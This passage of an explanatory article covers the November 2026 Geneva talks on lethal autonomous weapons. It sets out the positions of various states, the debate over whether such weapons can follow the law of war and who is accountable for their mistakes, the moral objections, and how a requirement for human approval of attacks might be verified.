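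The agreement is not binding. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### The November conference

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Before it, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to ban or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

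Counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted to start negotiating. Of these, 70 belonged to the convention, which is a majority of its members but not enough to start negotiations. According to LB.ua, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, although its former defence minister has described tests of drones that choose their own targets.

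At the preparatory meeting, Russia had said that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Diplomats told InfoCom that some formal sessions of the conference were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedural rules.

The American position was less negative. At the preparatory meeting, the US delegate praised the September agreement and asked for a mandate of several years, more meeting time and technical subgroups. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply the law to these weapons. Such sharing would produce useful information, but a state could take part for years without accepting any new limit.

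The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years, a group of governmental experts is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol, according to A News. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

The new mandate is stronger than the old one because it requires the group to produce an instrument instead of a list of elements. This makes some kind of document by 2028 more likely. It raises the chances of a treaty much less, because the states that blocked negotiations this time can also block a binding protocol in two years.

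The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It noted that 163 states had called the month before, in a General Assembly committee, for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, said the delay put civilians at risk. The coalition had joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking for a protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

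Supporters of a treaty could leave the forum and negotiate among themselves. States did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States and Russia never joined. South Africa wants treaty negotiations but warned that moving them elsewhere would deepen divisions. A treaty among willing states might make autonomous weapons harder to sell or to justify in public, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them.

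### Can a weapon follow the law of war?

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main legal duties of attackers, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Software can help with the first when the target looks distinctive, as a tank does.

Proportionality is harder because it compares expected civilian harm with military advantage, and no sensor measures either directly. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage the day before an enemy offensive and almost none a week later. A drone might be able to count the people on the bridge from its camera images, but those images don't show how much the bridge matters to the campaign.

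A commander can avoid part of this problem with a cautious rule, such as attacking only when the software detects no civilians nearby. The weapon then doesn't have to weigh anything, but it must still detect civilians reliably, including those inside a building or under trees, and the rule must remain suitable until the weapon stops.

The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that works on the law of war, proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which are military whatever they are doing. A house becomes a lawful target only because of how somebody uses it, which is much harder to recognise from the air. The restriction would rule out many attacks that the law now permits, so an army short of options might resist it.

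The ICRC also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. Soldiers become unlawful targets when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and software that recognises a uniform may not detect either condition.

### Who answers for a mistake?

In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the expert group, Stop Killer Robots welcomed a draft that said responsibility can't pass to a machine. Agreeing on that principle doesn't settle which person is responsible. Suppose the drone in the example mistakes a bus for a gun. The commander set sensible limits, the testers had never seen that kind of bus, and the programmers left the company two years ago. Perhaps none of them committed a crime.

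Ordinary weapons can produce the same result. If a shell hits a bus that turned into the road after the gun fired, the gunner may be blameless. The state remains responsible for what its forces do with either kind of weapon, and a commander who ignored a known fault could be personally guilty. Autonomous weapons make the problem worse mainly because more people are involved and the cause is harder to find. Good records would help, so it is unfortunate that the September text dropped traceability.

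### The objection that accuracy can't answer

The moral objection would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called the autonomous targeting of people a moral red line, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, considers it morally repugnant. At the September talks, a representative of the Holy See quoted Pope Leo XIV as saying that moral judgment can never be reduced to a machine's calculation.

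The argument for human control is usually about dignity. A soldier who shoots somebody has at least considered the victim as a human being and could have decided not to fire, whereas nobody has considered that particular victim when software fires because sensor readings match a profile.

One difficulty with the dignity argument is that soldiers already kill people they never see. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider each person there. The crew does choose the place and time of the attack, but so does a commander who sends a drone into a small area for a few minutes. The argument is therefore stronger against a weapon that searches for targets for days than against one with tight limits on area and time.

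It is also hard to reconcile with the distinction that the Red Cross wants to draw between people and objects. A drone that selects a tank kills its crew without anyone considering them either. The distinction makes more sense as a practical one, because a tank is easier to identify than a combatant on foot.

The hardest objection to a ban is that machines might kill fewer civilians. If they did, refusing to use them on grounds of dignity would mean accepting extra deaths. Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody has shown this for weapons that target people in real combat, or that some ways of killing are wrong even if they reduce civilian deaths. Good evidence could overturn the first reply but not the second, so the two sides may never agree.

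### Is existing law enough?

Russia, Türkiye and others point out that the law of war already applies to every weapon. An army may not use a drone that can't tell soldiers from civilians, whether or not a new treaty mentions drones. Türkiye also insisted that the word "must" in the September text only reflects duties that states already have.

This is a good reply to the claim that no law governs autonomous weapons, but general duties leave a lot of room for disagreement about particular limits. One army may think a ten-day search for targets is compatible with taking precautions, while another may allow only ten minutes. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" if states don't agree on something more specific.

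States have added specific rules to general law before. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers bans one kind of weapon outright, so nobody has to argue about whether each use causes unnecessary suffering. A similar ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be fairly clear, but a rule requiring "meaningful human control" would be much less so. A treaty that merely repeated the phrase might leave the present disagreement unresolved.

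### Verifying that there is an operator

Even if a treaty required a person to approve each attack, compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but an approval step may be a single setting in a drone's software, and the same hardware could work with or without it. An army could show inspectors the version that waits for a person, then change the setting on a thousand drones that evening.

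The September talks left open how states should review their own weapons after modifying them. The United States said this issue needs more time. France agreed, and also wanted further work on limiting a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings. Türkiye understands the agreed elements to mean that each state carries out legal reviews according to its own obligations, and it objects to any reading that would require states to share source code.

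Inspectors could partly avoid the dispute over source code by recording a digital fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. They could return later and check that the number was the same without reading the code. However, they would need access to the drones and a way to verify that each one reported its true fingerprint. They would also need to test what the approved version does.

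Frequent updates would make inspection very laborious. If an army had 20 models of drone and updated each every two weeks, inspectors would have to test 520 new versions a year. In a war, few armies would wait for foreign inspectors to finish before installing an update that defeats a new decoy.

Hardware offers a firmer check in a few cases. A drone without a computer capable of recognising targets can't select them, whatever software its owner installs. But terminal guidance uses much the same computer as autonomous target selection, so a ban on the hardware would also rule out drones that use terminal guidance to hit targets their pilots have chosen.

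Records are probably more useful. An army could store each approval on the operator's equipment, together with the picture the operator saw and the time spent looking at it. These records would survive the drone's destruction, and a series of one-second approvals would suggest that the operator was exercising little judgment. But the army would control the records and could withhold or forge them.

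Outsiders sometimes find evidence in the wreckage, as Ukrainian analysts did with the V2U and the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia. Encryption would make that harder, and wreckage can reveal a violation only after the attack. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but armies had little to gain from breaking it. An army that keeps losing drones to jammers could gain a lot by removing the approval step.
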